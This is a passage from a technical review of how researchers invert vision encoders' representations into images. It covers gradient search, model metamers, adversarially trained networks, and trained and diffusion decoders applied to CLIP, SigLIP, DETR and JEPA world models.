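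The images from the search were less realistic. With CLIP, the image of a dog kept the trees behind it and something green around its neck, but the legs and tail were badly formed. Shirahama and colleagues infer that CLIP's representation contains little information about anatomy. Stable Diffusion could have caused the malformed legs, but CLIP's representation of this dog was still almost the same as that of the real one. With ResNet-50, the dogs lacked the green object, and the cars took on red from a roof in the background. With the third encoder, a large vision transformer, the images preserved more detail but tended to enlarge the main object and lose its surroundings. Shirahama and colleagues connect the extra detail with the transformer's higher ImageNet accuracy (88.6% against 77.4% for ResNet-50), although the two encoders also differ in size and design.

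A target may also have no matching image. CLIP places captions and images in the same space, so Shirahama and colleagues searched for images with the same representation as a caption. The resulting images looked nothing like the photographs the captions described, and their representations remained far from the target. The caption vectors were over four times as long as the photograph vectors (9.8 against 2.2). When the target was a photograph's representation made 20% longer or shorter, the search produced reasonable images. Shirahama and colleagues conclude that no real image has a caption's representation. The successful control makes this likely, though a failed search can't prove it.

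### Networks trained to resist adversarial changes

The prior can also enter through the encoder's own training. An adversarial example is an image with a change too small for people to notice that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. In adversarial training, a program looks for the most harmful small change to each training image, and the network learns to classify the changed image correctly:

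$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L_\theta$ for its classification error on an image $x$ with label $y$, and $\varepsilon$ for the largest allowed size of the change $\delta$.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained one ResNet-50 in this way and another normally. They then inverted both without any penalty, often starting from an unrelated photograph instead of noise. For the normal network, the result often still looked like the starting photograph even though its representation nearly matched the target photograph's, much as the two-pixel search kept the difference it started with. For the robust network, the result resembled the target photograph in its main features, whatever the starting point. This also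 worked for photographs from categories outside the training data.

These inversions need no image prior during the search, but they still rely on assumptions. As their paper's title suggests, Engstrom and colleagues regard adversarial training itself as a prior, because people choose which changes the network should learn to ignore.

They argue that robust networks have better representations, in the sense that images with similar representations have similar content to a person. But the images the search produces might look better only because the gradient is smoother. Adversarial training limits how much a faint change to the pixels can alter the representation, so the search can't reach its target through faint, noise-like changes and has to make large, visible ones.

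To test this, Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the search could move from the starting photograph. With the normal network, the search came close to the target representation while staying near that photograph. With the robust network, it did so only when the limit was much larger than the $\varepsilon$ used in training, so the effect extends well beyond the small changes the network was trained to resist. This is good evidence but not proof, because a gradient search can fail to find a matching image even when one exists.

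Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, trained a simple decoder on a robust encoder's representations and obtained better reconstructions than from standard encoders. This method doesn't follow the gradient for each image, so a smoother search path can't fully explain the improvement.

### Showing the images to people

In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to people. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural image does. Feather and others introduced a test using model metamers in a 2019 conference paper, and *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) extended it to many more networks. If a layer discards only differences that also don't matter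 to people, people should recognise the object in every metamer made from that layer.

The experiments used 400 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, chair and truck. For each photograph and each layer studied, the search started from noise and ran for 24,000 steps without a penalty. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far better than two random images' activations matched each other, and if the network put it in the same category as the original. Participants saw an image for 0.3 seconds, then a noise pattern, and then chose among 16 icons, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Each person saw only one version of each photograph. The 270 participants who passed the checks for attention and understanding each took part in one of 12 online experiments.

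In the earlier laboratory pilot, people named the right category for 88.8% of natural photographs, and the online participants did about as well or better. They also recognised most networks' early-layer metamers, which looked much like the originals. But accuracy fell from layer to layer, to close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. This happened for all five standard networks in the first experiment (22 participants) and all five networks trained on larger datasets in the second (21 participants). Self-supervised networks gave similar results, so labels are not the cause. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, didn't help either. Two speech-recognition networks showed the same decline when 20 people tried to identify spoken words.

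Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier to recognise in every variant tested, though still harder than natural photographs. Three further results bear on whether smoother gradients explain this:

- Training with random changes of the same size brought no such benefit.
- Adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties to the search on a standard AlexNet improved recognition, but less than adversarial training did.
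- Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31).

Other networks usually misclassified the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50, but classified those of robust networks more accurately. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of a standard network's invariances are specific to that network, and that adversarial training removes some of them. Given this finding and the decoder result, adversarial training probably changes the representation itself rather than only improving the search. These results don't show that robust networks retain more information.

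*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks remain unrecognisable. When the search switched between several networks every few steps, so that the image had to match all of them, it could produce natural-looking, recognisable images even for late layers. These *ensemble* metamers support the idea that unrecognisable metamers reflect the peculiarities of individual networks.

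A noise-like metamer of a dog shows only that the layer gives nearly the same numbers to the metamer and the original image. It is not a picture of what the network represents when it processes a dog. Such noise practically never occurs among photographs, so $p(x|z)$ gives it almost no weight, and a good decoder trained on photographs would hardly ever return it. Feather and colleagues also point out that passing the test means little by itself, since a network that returned its input unchanged would pass. People may also have metamers of their own, which nobody can generate without access to the brain's full responses. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and design made the networks' metamers more recognisable, so unrecognisable metamers are not inevitable.

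The search is useful for learning what an encoder ignores because it needs no decoder and checks every image against the encoder. But each run yields only one image, and a run for CLIP took Shirahama and colleagues about two and a half hours on one graphics card. Three such images can show that an encoder ignores some difference, but not how common that difference is among all matching images. More runs would not entirely solve this, because the search may not sample the matching images evenly, as Feather and colleagues note. Adding a penalty biases the sample further, towards smooth images or towards images like the photographs a diffusion model was trained on.

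## Training a decoder to return one image per representation

A trained decoder is much faster than a search for each image, but it doesn't check its output against the encoder.

### The procedure

Researchers first freeze the encoder, so that its weights no longer change. They run many photographs through it and keep each photograph $x_i$ with its representation $f(x_i)$. Then they train a second network $g$ to predict the pixels from the representation, usually by minimising

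$$\sum_i \|x_i - g(f(x_i))\|^2 .$$

Dosovitskiy and Brox test the decoder on photographs it did not see in training. Because squared error favours blurred averages, they take the amount of blur as a sign of how much variation the encoder ignores.

If the encoder were trained along with the decoder, it would learn to keep more information for the decoder, and the images would describe a different network. For comparison, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained AlexNet's weights together with a second set of decoders, making each encoder-decoder pair an autoencoder with the same architecture. The reconstruction error for the upper layers fell sharply, and even the last convolutional layer gave almost perfect reconstructions. The frozen AlexNet therefore loses much of the detail because of what it learned, not because its layers are too small to hold it.

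The length of training also affects how good a decoder's reconstructions are. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) shows how the reconstruction of one unseen example changes as a decoder is trained for a frozen world model. The reconstruction keeps getting closer to the original, although the representation stays the same. Someone who stopped training early would blame the encoder for the decoder's faults, and there is often no obvious point at which to stop.

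### Recovering a picture from class scores

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers look very much like the input but lose fine detail from layer to layer. Reconstruction quality drops most at the first fully connected layer, which mixes information from all positions, and the error there is about twice that of the layer before. Reconstructions from the last layer still show colours and the approximate positions of objects.

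At these depths, the search by Mahendran and Vedaldi produced sharper images but lost both colour and position. The two results are compatible because the search can return any image whose representation is close enough to the target, including one with flamingos in the wrong places, whereas the decoder has learned which positions and colours usually go with a representation in real photographs.

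AlexNet's last layer gives a score $s_k$ to each of 1,000 categories, and the network converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The logarithms of the class probabilities equal the scores, apart from one constant added to all of them, so decoding an image from the scores is practically the same as decoding it from the probabilities. To test whether the colours in the decoded image come from the representation, Dosovitskiy and Brox took a photograph of a red apple and made green and blue versions of it. The decoder recovered the colours precisely. The blue apple matters most, because a decoder that relied on its prior would be unlikely to produce one.

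They then decoded edited versions of the scores. Setting the five highest to zero barely harmed the reconstruction, while keeping only those five lost most of the image. Dosovitskiy and Brox conclude that most of the information is in the small probabilities of categories that the network did not predict. The first result supports this well. The second is weaker evidence, because it keeps only 5 of the 1,000 numbers and gives the decoder a kind of input unlike any it was trained on.

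In the first fully connected layer, many of the 4,096 numbers are zero. Replacing every nonzero number with one fixed value hardly changed the reconstruction, so nearly all the information this decoder uses is in which numbers are nonzero, not in how large they are. The autoencoders of the same design did not encode information this way and were very sensitive to such changes.

Editing an image before computing its features can also reveal detail that the decoder filled in. HOG features describe edges and largely remove the overall brightness of an image, yet the decoder for HOG restored dark and light regions well. To check whether the features retained a faint trace of brightness, Dosovitskiy and Brox multiplied the pixel values by 10 or 0.1 before computing the features. The reconstruction hardly changed, so the decoder must have inferred the brightness from the pattern of edges and from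 what it had learned about photographs.

### Comparing SigLIP with SigLIP 2

Allakhverdov and colleagues (2025) used reconstruction to compare encoders. Their decoder has four transformer blocks followed by layers that enlarge the grid to the size of the image. They trained a separate decoder for each encoder on 115,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and set aside another 4,000 for validation. Before decoding, they scaled the vector at each grid position to length 1, which suppresses outliers but discards any information the encoder stores in the vector's length.

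The main comparison covers SigLIP and SigLIP 2 at 224, 256, 384 and 512 pixels per side. To score a reconstruction $\hat{x}$, Allakhverdov and colleagues passed it and the original $x$ through a third network $S$, either a CLIP model or a large SigLIP 2 model, and computed the cosine similarity

$$\cos\big(S(x), S(\hat{x})\big) = \frac{S(x)\cdot S(\hat{x})}{\|S(x)\|\,\|S(\hat{x})\|},$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. SigLIP 2 scored higher at every resolution with both scoring networks. In tests on 1,000 images, the largest of the sixteen p-values was 0.00022, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. That does not make the difference large. With 1,000 pairs, even a small advantage produces a tiny p-value if it is consistent.

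Allakhverdov and colleagues attribute the advantage to the image-based tasks in SigLIP 2's training. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of those tasks, because SigLIP 2 was also trained on multilingual data and learned to write captions, which is a text task. Finding the cause would require training otherwise identical encoders and adding one task at a time.

Scoring reconstructions with SigLIP 2 is also a problem, because the score misses errors in whatever SigLIP 2 models tend to discard, and these are the errors one would expect in reconstructions from SigLIP 2. The CLIP model's scores agree, which makes this less likely to explain the whole result. But CLIP scores miss some errors too, and a reconstruction with the right objects can score well even if their texture or exact position is wrong. The decoders were trained to reduce pixel error, which the similarity score does not measure.

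Allakhverdov and colleagues also ranked other encoders by the same scores. They report better reconstructions at higher resolutions, with InternViT, SigLIP 2 at 512 pixels and SAM as examples, and higher scores for encoders trained on image-based tasks. The ranked encoders differ in several ways at once:

| Encoder | Pixels per side | Representation | Numbers per input value | Main training signal |
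|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five CLIP-type models | 224 | 14 × 14 × 768 | 1.0 | Captions |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 512 | 32 × 32 × 768 | 1.0 | Captions and image-based tasks |
| InternViT, two versions | 448 | 32 × 32 × 1,024 | 1.7 | Captions and alignment with a language model |
| DINOv2 | 518 | 37 × 37 × 768 | 1.3 | Images alone |
| SAM | 1,024 | 64 × 64 × 768 | 1.0 | Outlines of objects |

All the CLIP-type models have the lowest resolution, so the ranking can't separate the effects of training and input size. InternViT does well without the image-based tasks that SigLIP 2 added, which suggests that resolution or the size of the representation explains part of the ranking. Higher resolution may also make the test easier, because the scoring networks take images of 224 or 256 pixels. A reconstruction of 1,024 pixels has to be shrunk before scoring, which averages away small errors.

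### Swapping red and blue inside the representation

The colour test from the same study is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on how good the reconstructions are overall. Swapping a pixel's red and blue values is a simple linear operation. It turns a pixel with red 200, green 120 and blue 40 into one with red 40, green 120 and blue 200. The green value and the sum of red and blue (240) stay the same, while red minus blue changes sign, from 160 to −160. A second swap restores the original pixel.

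Allakhverdov and colleagues supposed that a matrix $Q$ does the same to the 768 numbers at each position of the grid. If $v$ is the vector at some position for the original photograph and $v^*$ the vector at the same position for the swapped one, then

$$v^* \approx Qv, \qquad Q^\top Q = I, \qquad QQ = I .$$

The first condition on $Q$ makes it orthogonal, so it preserves lengths and angles. The second means that applying $Q$ twice returns the original vector. Such a matrix leaves some directions unchanged and reverses all directions perpendicular to them, just as the pixel operation reverses only the difference between red and blue.

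They encoded 1,024 photographs and their swapped versions, then solved for the orthogonal matrix $Q$ that minimises $\sum \|Qv - v^*\|^2$ over all images and positions. This standard problem has an exact solution, $Q = UV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are the orthogonal matrices in the singular value decomposition $\sum v^* v^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$. Finally, they replaced this solution with a nearby matrix that is its own inverse.

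For new photographs, Allakhverdov and colleagues then compared two images. They made the first by swapping the photograph's colours, encoding it and decoding it. They made the second by encoding the original photograph, multiplying each vector by $Q$ and decoding the result. For SigLIP 2, the two images were nearly identical. Both passed through the same decoder, so its blur affects them equally. The decoder was not used to fit $Q$, and it was not trained on any of the photographs used for that. The swap also turns skin bluish and blue skies orange, so a decoder that filled in colours from its prior would have restored the usual ones.

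To check whether the pattern came from the symmetry they had built into $Q$, the researchers repeated the fit with orthogonality as the only condition and then with no condition. The unrestricted matrix also left most directions nearly unchanged or nearly reversed, so the pattern comes from the encoder. Because every fitted matrix worked on one position at a time, the result shows that the swap doesn't require changes in how information spreads between positions, but it doesn't rule out that colour also affects this.

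*Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders*, a later version of the study, also uses vision-language models to confirm that the swap changed the colours of the depicted objects.

Allakhverdov and colleagues then fitted a linear map from the representations of grey photographs to those of the colour originals. On new grey photographs, the map gave plausible colours to skin, grass, trees and sky. Grey photographs contain no colour, so the map itself supplies it. It can do this because the encoder represents objects in a way that lets a single matrix assign each its usual colour.

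### Inverting an object detector stage by stage

A network with many stages needs many decoders, and those for the late stages are large. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, which they revised in October 2026, train a small inverse network for each stage instead. It predicts the representation one stage earlier, and a chain of these networks leads back to the pixels:

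$$\hat{x} = g_1(g_2(\cdots g_j(z_j)))$$

Here $z_j$ is the representation after stage $j$, and $g_j$ is the inverse of that stage.

The main subject is DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects and names them. It has a convolutional backbone, a mixing stage that exchanges information between positions, an object stage that collects candidate objects, and a final stage that predicts boxes and categories. DETR's designers call the two middle stages its encoder and decoder, although neither produces images. The chain of decoders for DETR needs 96 million trainable weights, while separate decoders that each map directly to pixels need 358 million.

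The direct decoders had lower pixel error than the chain. For the object stage, the direct decoder's mean squared error was 0.064. The chain's was 0.094, which is worse than always returning the average photograph, so by this measure the chain gives no evidence of what the object stage retains. But the chain's pictures contain recognisable objects in strong colours, while the direct decoder's are mostly grey. When Rathjens and colleagues ran DETR on the reconstructions, its detection score was 0.03 for the chain and 0.00 for the direct decoder, out of a maximum of 1.

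Rathjens and colleagues explain that each inverse in the chain has to make up for information missing at its own stage, so it produces plausible content there. Averaging a red bus and a blue bus in pixels gives a dull purple bus, but an average of their representations may decode to something like an ordinary bus. This makes the pictures easier to read and lets the prior add detail at more points. Typical-looking objects in the output could therefore come from the inverses.

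For their central finding, Rathjens and colleagues recoloured single objects in photographs and decoded an image from every stage. The new colours were still visible after the backbone, faded in the mixing stage and had almost disappeared by the object stage. A green stop sign became red again, and a giraffe without colour became yellow. In the Vision Transformer (ViT), an image classifier, the new colours remained at every stage.

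Measurements support only part of this. The reconstructions from an image's six recolourings became more alike up to DETR's mixing stage, but at the object stage they again differed as much as the inputs, which Rathjens and colleagues attribute to distorted shapes. A test that needs no decoder is more convincing. When the researchers recoloured whole images, DETR's detection performance did not drop, while ViT's accuracy fell. However, the two networks have different tasks, and colour may help more with ImageNet's 1,000 categories than with the 90 or so in COCO.

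Shapes also changed. In images decoded from later stages, a person's raised hand was lowered, sunflowers became a generic green plant, and a man with a tie acquired a suit. Objects that DETR failed to detect, such as a bicycle, faded from stage to stage. Where DETR wrongly detected a second fire hydrant, images from later stages took on features of one. These sequences suggest where in the network an error arises, though the inverses may have added some details, such as the suit, because they learned which objects go together.

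Rathjens and colleagues replaced a random fifth of the position vectors with identical noise. The damaged positions could not be identified in DETR's reconstructions because the inverse backbone had filled the gaps with plausible content. They then trained a version that reconstructs each image patch only from the vector at that position. Its images were much worse, but the damaged positions were visible in them. With ViT, the noise stayed visible in the affected patches even after passing through the whole network.

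To find out why DETR and ViT differ, Rathjens and colleagues changed one factor at a time. A network with ViT's architecture but different training data still preserved detail, and pictures from a DETR retrained to classify ImageNet photographs still drifted towards typical objects, so neither the data nor the detection task seems to be the main cause. Removing the upper blocks of DETR's backbone weakened the drift and made the pictures more faithful, but accuracy fell by about 15% in the smallest version. They conclude that the backbone is a major cause but not necessarily the only one, and they still find it hard to trace particular features of a picture to particular stages.

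### Decoders for world models

JEPA world models work without decoding their representations into pixels. To control a robot, a planning program encodes a picture of the goal, tries many action sequences in the world model and picks the one whose predicted representation is closest to the goal's. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), for example, representations from one world model serve as intermediate goals for another, and the researchers decode them into pictures only for human viewers.

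*V-JEPA 2* trains a decoder with squared error to turn the representation of each frame in a robot video into an image. It then applies the decoder unchanged to the world model's predictions, for instance to compare moving the arm with the gripper closed and with it open. Because the decoder is deterministic and decodes each frame separately, any difference between two decoded frames must come from a difference between their representations, and the decoder can't use a neighbouring frame to repair a bad prediction. However, the images blur wherever the representation doesn't determine a detail, and small objects may vanish because they contribute little to the squared error.

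*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) uses a diffusion decoder. The encoder processes only every fourth frame, but the decoder produces all of them, so it has to fill in the three frames in between. Five predictions per second therefore become a video of 20 frames per second. Suppose the gripper briefly loses a cup and catches it again between two predictions. The representations before and after could be the same, and the video would show a steady grip. Smooth motion in such a video is therefore not evidence that the world model predicted the motion, and most frames have no prediction to compare them with.

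The videos are more useful for comparing world models. Zholus and colleagues decoded predictions from models with 0.3, 2 and 8 billion weights, using the same encoder and decoder. Contact between gripper and object, and changes of shape such as folding, appeared only with the larger models. The robots' behaviour, which does not depend on the decoder, fits this. In a simulated task that required pushing an object, no model succeeded until training had used about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, and on a real robot only models with at least 2 billion weights kept the gripper closed after grasping.

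### Encoded frames and predicted frames

Both decoders learned from encoded frames, while the representations of interest are predictions. Let $z$ be the encoding of the frame $x$ that really followed, and $\hat{z}$ the world model's prediction of it. The error in the decoded image then has two parts:

$$x - g(\hat{z}) = \big(x - g(z)\big) + \big(g(z) - g(\hat{z})\big)$$

Some of the error in an image decoded from a prediction comes from the encoder and decoder, and would remain even if the prediction were perfect. The rest comes from the difference between the prediction and the real encoding, but the decoder can exaggerate or hide that difference. If a cup is equally likely to fall left or right, a world model that returns a single prediction may output a vector between the representations of the two outcomes. No real frame has this representation, so the decoder's training doesn't guarantee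 what it will draw. It might show two faint cups, one clear cup on the left, or none.

Training the decoder on predictions would remove the unfamiliar inputs, but the decoder would then learn to correct the world model's consistent errors, which is worse because the pictures would no longer show them. If the model always placed the cup two centimetres too far left, the decoder would learn to draw it two centimetres further right.

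In *FactorJEPA*, Wanaskar, Jena and colleagues (2026) therefore exclude predictions from the decoder's training. They compare ways of adapting V-JEPA 2.1 to crowded Indian streets, including their own predictor, which treats scene layout, road users and their interactions separately. For each of two model sizes, they train one decoder on encoded frames, freeze it and use it for all the compared models. If each model had its own decoder, a good decoder could make a poor prediction look better than it was. A shared decoder avoids this if all the models predict in the same representation space. Otherwise, it favours the model whose representations are most like those the decoder was trained on.

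As a control, Wanaskar and colleagues also decode the real future representation. This gives $g(z)$, which separates the two parts of the error. They warn that their decoder may still blur the image, miss small road users or merge several possible futures into one, and that a plausible image does not show that the prediction is correct.

*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) shows how hard such pictures are to interpret. Its decoder draws a T-shaped block in the right place but with a blurry rotation. The blur appears in both the encoded and the predicted frames, so prediction can't be its only cause. Irrelevant objects in the scene almost completely vanish from the predicted frames. In a second task, some of them appear in the wrong place, which the paper attributes to hallucination by the decoder. Decoding representations of the real future frames would test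 that explanation. If the objects appeared in their correct places, the decoder could draw them, and the fault would lie in the predicted representations or in how the decoder handles them.

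## Drawing many images from one representation

When a decoder returns only one image, a viewer cannot tell which details it filled in. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (Shi, Yang et al., 2026) shows a photograph of a grey Christmas hat that turned red when such a decoder reconstructed it from an encoder's last layer. Nothing in the reconstructed image shows that the decoder supplied the colour. If the decoder could draw many images from the same representation, and the hats came out in several colours, the viewer would know that the colour had not come from the representation.

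### How a diffusion model receives a representation

Bordes and colleagues built such a decoder from an existing diffusion network. They trained it on pairs of a photograph $x$ and its representation $z = f(x)$ from a frozen encoder, without labels. At each training step, a program mixes the photograph with random noise $\epsilon$, and the network learns to predict that noise:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, z)\|^2, \qquad x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

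The network hardly needs $z$ when there is little noise, because $x_t$ still shows most of the picture. But it has to learn to use $z$ when $x_t$ is almost pure noise, since $z$ is then its only information about the original photograph.

The representation $z$ enters the network in every block. A small layer compresses its 2,048 numbers to 512, and from these the network computes a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for each channel of its activations. It normalises an activation $a$ to $\hat{a}$, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then replaces it with $\gamma(z)\,\hat{a} + \beta(z)$. After training, a researcher keeps $z$ fixed and starts the denoising from new random noise for each image.

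It is hard for the decoder to learn how much its images should vary, because the training data usually pair each representation $z$ with a single photograph. The decoder can learn the variation only by generalising from similar representations. If it generalises too broadly, its samples vary more than the preimage does, and if it memorises the pairs, they vary less. IC-GAN, an earlier generator, learned to produce up to 50 neighbouring photographs for each representation. Its images varied more than those of Bordes and colleagues and had representations further from the target.

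The number of samples also matters. Suppose a representation does not determine the colour of a hat, and 70% of the photographs compatible with it show a red one. Even with a perfect decoder, three samples would all show red hats 34% of the time ($0.7^3$), and nine samples would 4% of the time. The main comparisons by Bordes and colleagues show three to nine samples per representation.

### Backbone and projector

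During self-supervised training, a small network called the projector usually sits on top of the main network, the backbone. The training objective applies only to the projector's output, but researchers tend to discard the projector afterwards because the backbone's representation works better for tasks such as classification. In the four methods that Bordes and colleagues compared, linear probes on the backbone identified the ImageNet category of 69% to 75% of photographs, compared with 61% to 65% for probes on the projector.

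To see what the projector loses, they trained a separate diffusion decoder for each representation. Samples from one projector representation varied much more than samples from one backbone representation, which differed little, and sometimes showed a different category of object. Differences between the decoders could explain part of this gap, but the linear probes, which use no decoder, also perform better on the backbone.

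The training objective rewards similar outputs for altered copies of a photograph, such as crops and versions with different colours. Many researchers had concluded that the representations they use are invariant to these alterations. Bordes and colleagues tested this by altering a test photograph, encoding it and drawing three images from the representation. Images from the backbone reflected the object's size, the background colours and whether the photograph was grey or coloured. Images from the projector still reflected the object's size, but mostly not the greyness or the background colours. Training had therefore produced much of the expected invariance, but in the projector, which researchers discard after training.

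The decoder's prior is the same before and after the alteration, so a consistent change in the images must come from $z$. A lack of change is weaker evidence about $z$, but when a vertical shift of the photograph had no visible effect, the cause was probably the encoder, because a ResNet-50 averages over all positions in its last step.

The result also differs between methods. For Barlow Twins, one of the four, the backbone and projector gave similar images, except that the projector responded less to colour. Its projector outputs 8,192 numbers, compared with 256 for DINO's, so output size may explain some of the difference between the two methods. Bordes and colleagues judged all these images by eye, on a small number of photographs.

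The same procedure can help diagnose a failed encoder. One network was trained with crops as the only alteration. A linear probe on its representations reached 95% accuracy on the training photographs but only about 20% on new ones. Images decoded from its representation of a guitar had the guitar's colours but nothing of its shape. The network had apparently learned to match crops by colour and texture, which is easy when the colours are never altered. Another encoder showed a similar bias early in normal training. After one pass through the data, images decoded from its representation of a parrot showed vehicles in the parrot's colours. Shapes became clearer after five passes.

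*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* uses the method to compare its own encoder with MSN, which learns to give altered and partly masked copies of an image the same representation. Samples from MSN varied in the pose, size and even number of objects. Samples from the JEPA encoder kept the pose and varied mainly in fine detail and background. The difference in training could explain this, but the encoders also differ in size.

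### Encoding the samples again

Like Nash and colleagues, Bordes and colleagues checked their decoder by encoding its samples again. For each sample, they ranked ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs by how close their representations were to the sample's. A rank of 1 means the closest photograph is the one whose representation the decoder received. Among self-supervised methods, the mean rank was 1.00 for DINO and Barlow Twins, 1.01 for SwAV and 1.16 for SimCLR.

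For a network trained with labels, the mean rank was 5.65. Bordes and colleagues explain that this training moves photographs of the same category close together, so even a small error can bring a different photograph nearer. The higher rank means that a viewer has less assurance that the samples match the representation, but it doesn't prove that the samples are worse.

The good ranks rule out a decoder that ignores $z$ or merely draws some object of the right category. The decoder is also unlikely to be copying training photographs, because in the examples that Bordes and colleagues measured, the samples were closer to the target than any training photograph was.

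But a rank of 1 is not very demanding. Singling out one photograph among 50,000 takes only $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits of information, far less than a detailed picture contains. A sample can be some distance from the target and still be closer to it than to any other validation photograph. Like any check of this kind, the rank does not reveal which details the decoder filled in or whether the samples vary too little. A decoder that always returned the original photograph would score perfectly, and its samples would suggest that the representation fixes every detail.

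Bordes and colleagues also tried images unlike the training photographs, including maps that mark each region of a street scene with a flat colour. The decoder trained on ImageNet reconstructed these poorly. They then trained a second decoder on such maps, using the same DINO encoder, and its reconstructions almost matched the originals. The representation therefore did contain the information needed, at least when combined with what the second decoder had learned about how such maps look.

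### An apple that CLIP classifies as an iPod

Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, trained a diffusion decoder for CLIP's image representation. They built it for unCLIP, a system that generates pictures from captions and became the basis of OpenAI's DALL·E 2, but they also used the decoder to study CLIP.

Ramesh and colleagues describe an image by two parts, $(z, x_T)$. Here $z$ is CLIP's representation, and $x_T$ is a starting noise from which the decoder, given $z$, reproduces the original almost exactly. They compute $x_T$ by running the denoising backwards. If they add fresh randomness during denoising, they get variations of the image. Variations of a surrealist painting, for example, kept its clock and style while smaller details changed. They interpret the preserved content as information that CLIP captured.

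Their most striking example is a Granny Smith apple with the word "iPod" written over it. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its representation with those of several captions $t_k$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\tau \cos(z,\,t_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\tau \cos(z,\,t_j)}}$$

Given the labels Granny Smith, iPod and pizza, CLIP assigned a probability of 99.98% to iPod and 0.02% to Granny Smith. Yet most of the images decoded from the same representation showed apples, and none showed an iPod.

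The formula helps explain how both can be true. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 5,000, so the exponents differ by $\ln 5{,}000 \approx 8.5$. If $\tau$ is 100, as in OpenAI's published CLIP models, the two cosine similarities differ by only 0.085. A small change in the direction of $z$ can therefore reverse the classification while most of the 1,024 numbers in $z$ still represent an apple.

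The decoded apples show that the classifier's answer is a poor summary of the representation. They don't explain the answer, and a person who saw only these images would expect CLIP to choose "Granny Smith". The evidence may also be flawed, because Ramesh and colleagues describe making variations from the original image's $x_T$, which may itself preserve traces of the apple. Starting from unrelated noise would rule this out.

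In other cases the decoded image changes along with the classification. Bordes and colleagues altered the pixels of a dog photograph so that a classifier would label it "lion". With a network trained on labels, an alteration too faint to notice made the decoder produce a lion. With self-supervised networks, the decoder kept producing dogs until the alteration became visible. Unlike the word on the apple, the attack on the label-trained network had evidently changed most of what the decoder relies on.

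Ramesh and colleagues also decoded simplified representations. Principal component analysis finds the directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ in which representations vary most, in decreasing order. Keeping the first $k$ gives

$$z^{(k)} = \bar{z} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(u_i^\top (z-\bar{z})\big)\,u_i$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average representation. For their version of CLIP, 319 of the 1,024 directions were enough to rebuild the representations with less than 1% error. They decoded a few images with $k$ rising from 20 to 320, always from the same starting noise so that only the representation changed. With few directions, one scene contained food and perhaps a container. With more, these became tomatoes and a bottle.

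This suggests that the directions with the most variation describe the general kind of scene and the later ones describe the exact objects. However, removing a direction sets it to its average value rather than leaving it unspecified. The decoder was also never trained on such shortened representations, so some of the vagueness at low $k$ may come from how it handles unusual inputs.

Reconstructions of scenes with several objects often mixed up the objects' properties, for instance by swapping two objects' colours. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that CLIP's representation doesn't explicitly record which colour belongs to which object, but the decoder could also cause these errors. A more direct test would be to encode an image of a red cube on a blue cube, swap the colours and check whether the representation changes consistently.

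A further complication is guidance, a setting that makes diffusion outputs clearer but less varied. During training, Ramesh and colleagues replaced the representation with an empty value $\varnothing$ 10% of the time. The decoder can then predict the noise with and without $z$, and exaggerate the difference by a factor $s$:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,z)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

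At $s=1$ this is ordinary sampling. At higher values, the samples may agree on a detail partly because of $s$, so a viewer who wants to know which details $z$ does not determine should compare samples at several values of $s$.

### From one vector to a grid

Most of the decoders described so far receive one vector for the whole image. Many encoders first compute a grid of vectors and then average them into one, a step called pooling. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) decodes the grid instead. For ResNet-50, the grid has 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers each. *FeatInv* enlarges it to 32 by 32 positions and feeds it into a ControlNet, a trainable copy of parts of a diffusion model. The copy's outputs are added to those of the original model, a small version of Stable Diffusion, which stays frozen and supplies what it has already learned about images.

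For comparison, they trained the same kind of decoder on pooled vectors, copied to every position. They then generated 10,000 images for each version and passed them through the encoder's own classifier:

| Encoder | Same top category, grid | Same top category, pooled | FID, grid | FID, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63% | 22% | 12.3 | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 76% | 18% | 7.1 | 31.0 |
| SwinV2 | 81% | 23% | 11.6 | 36.2 |

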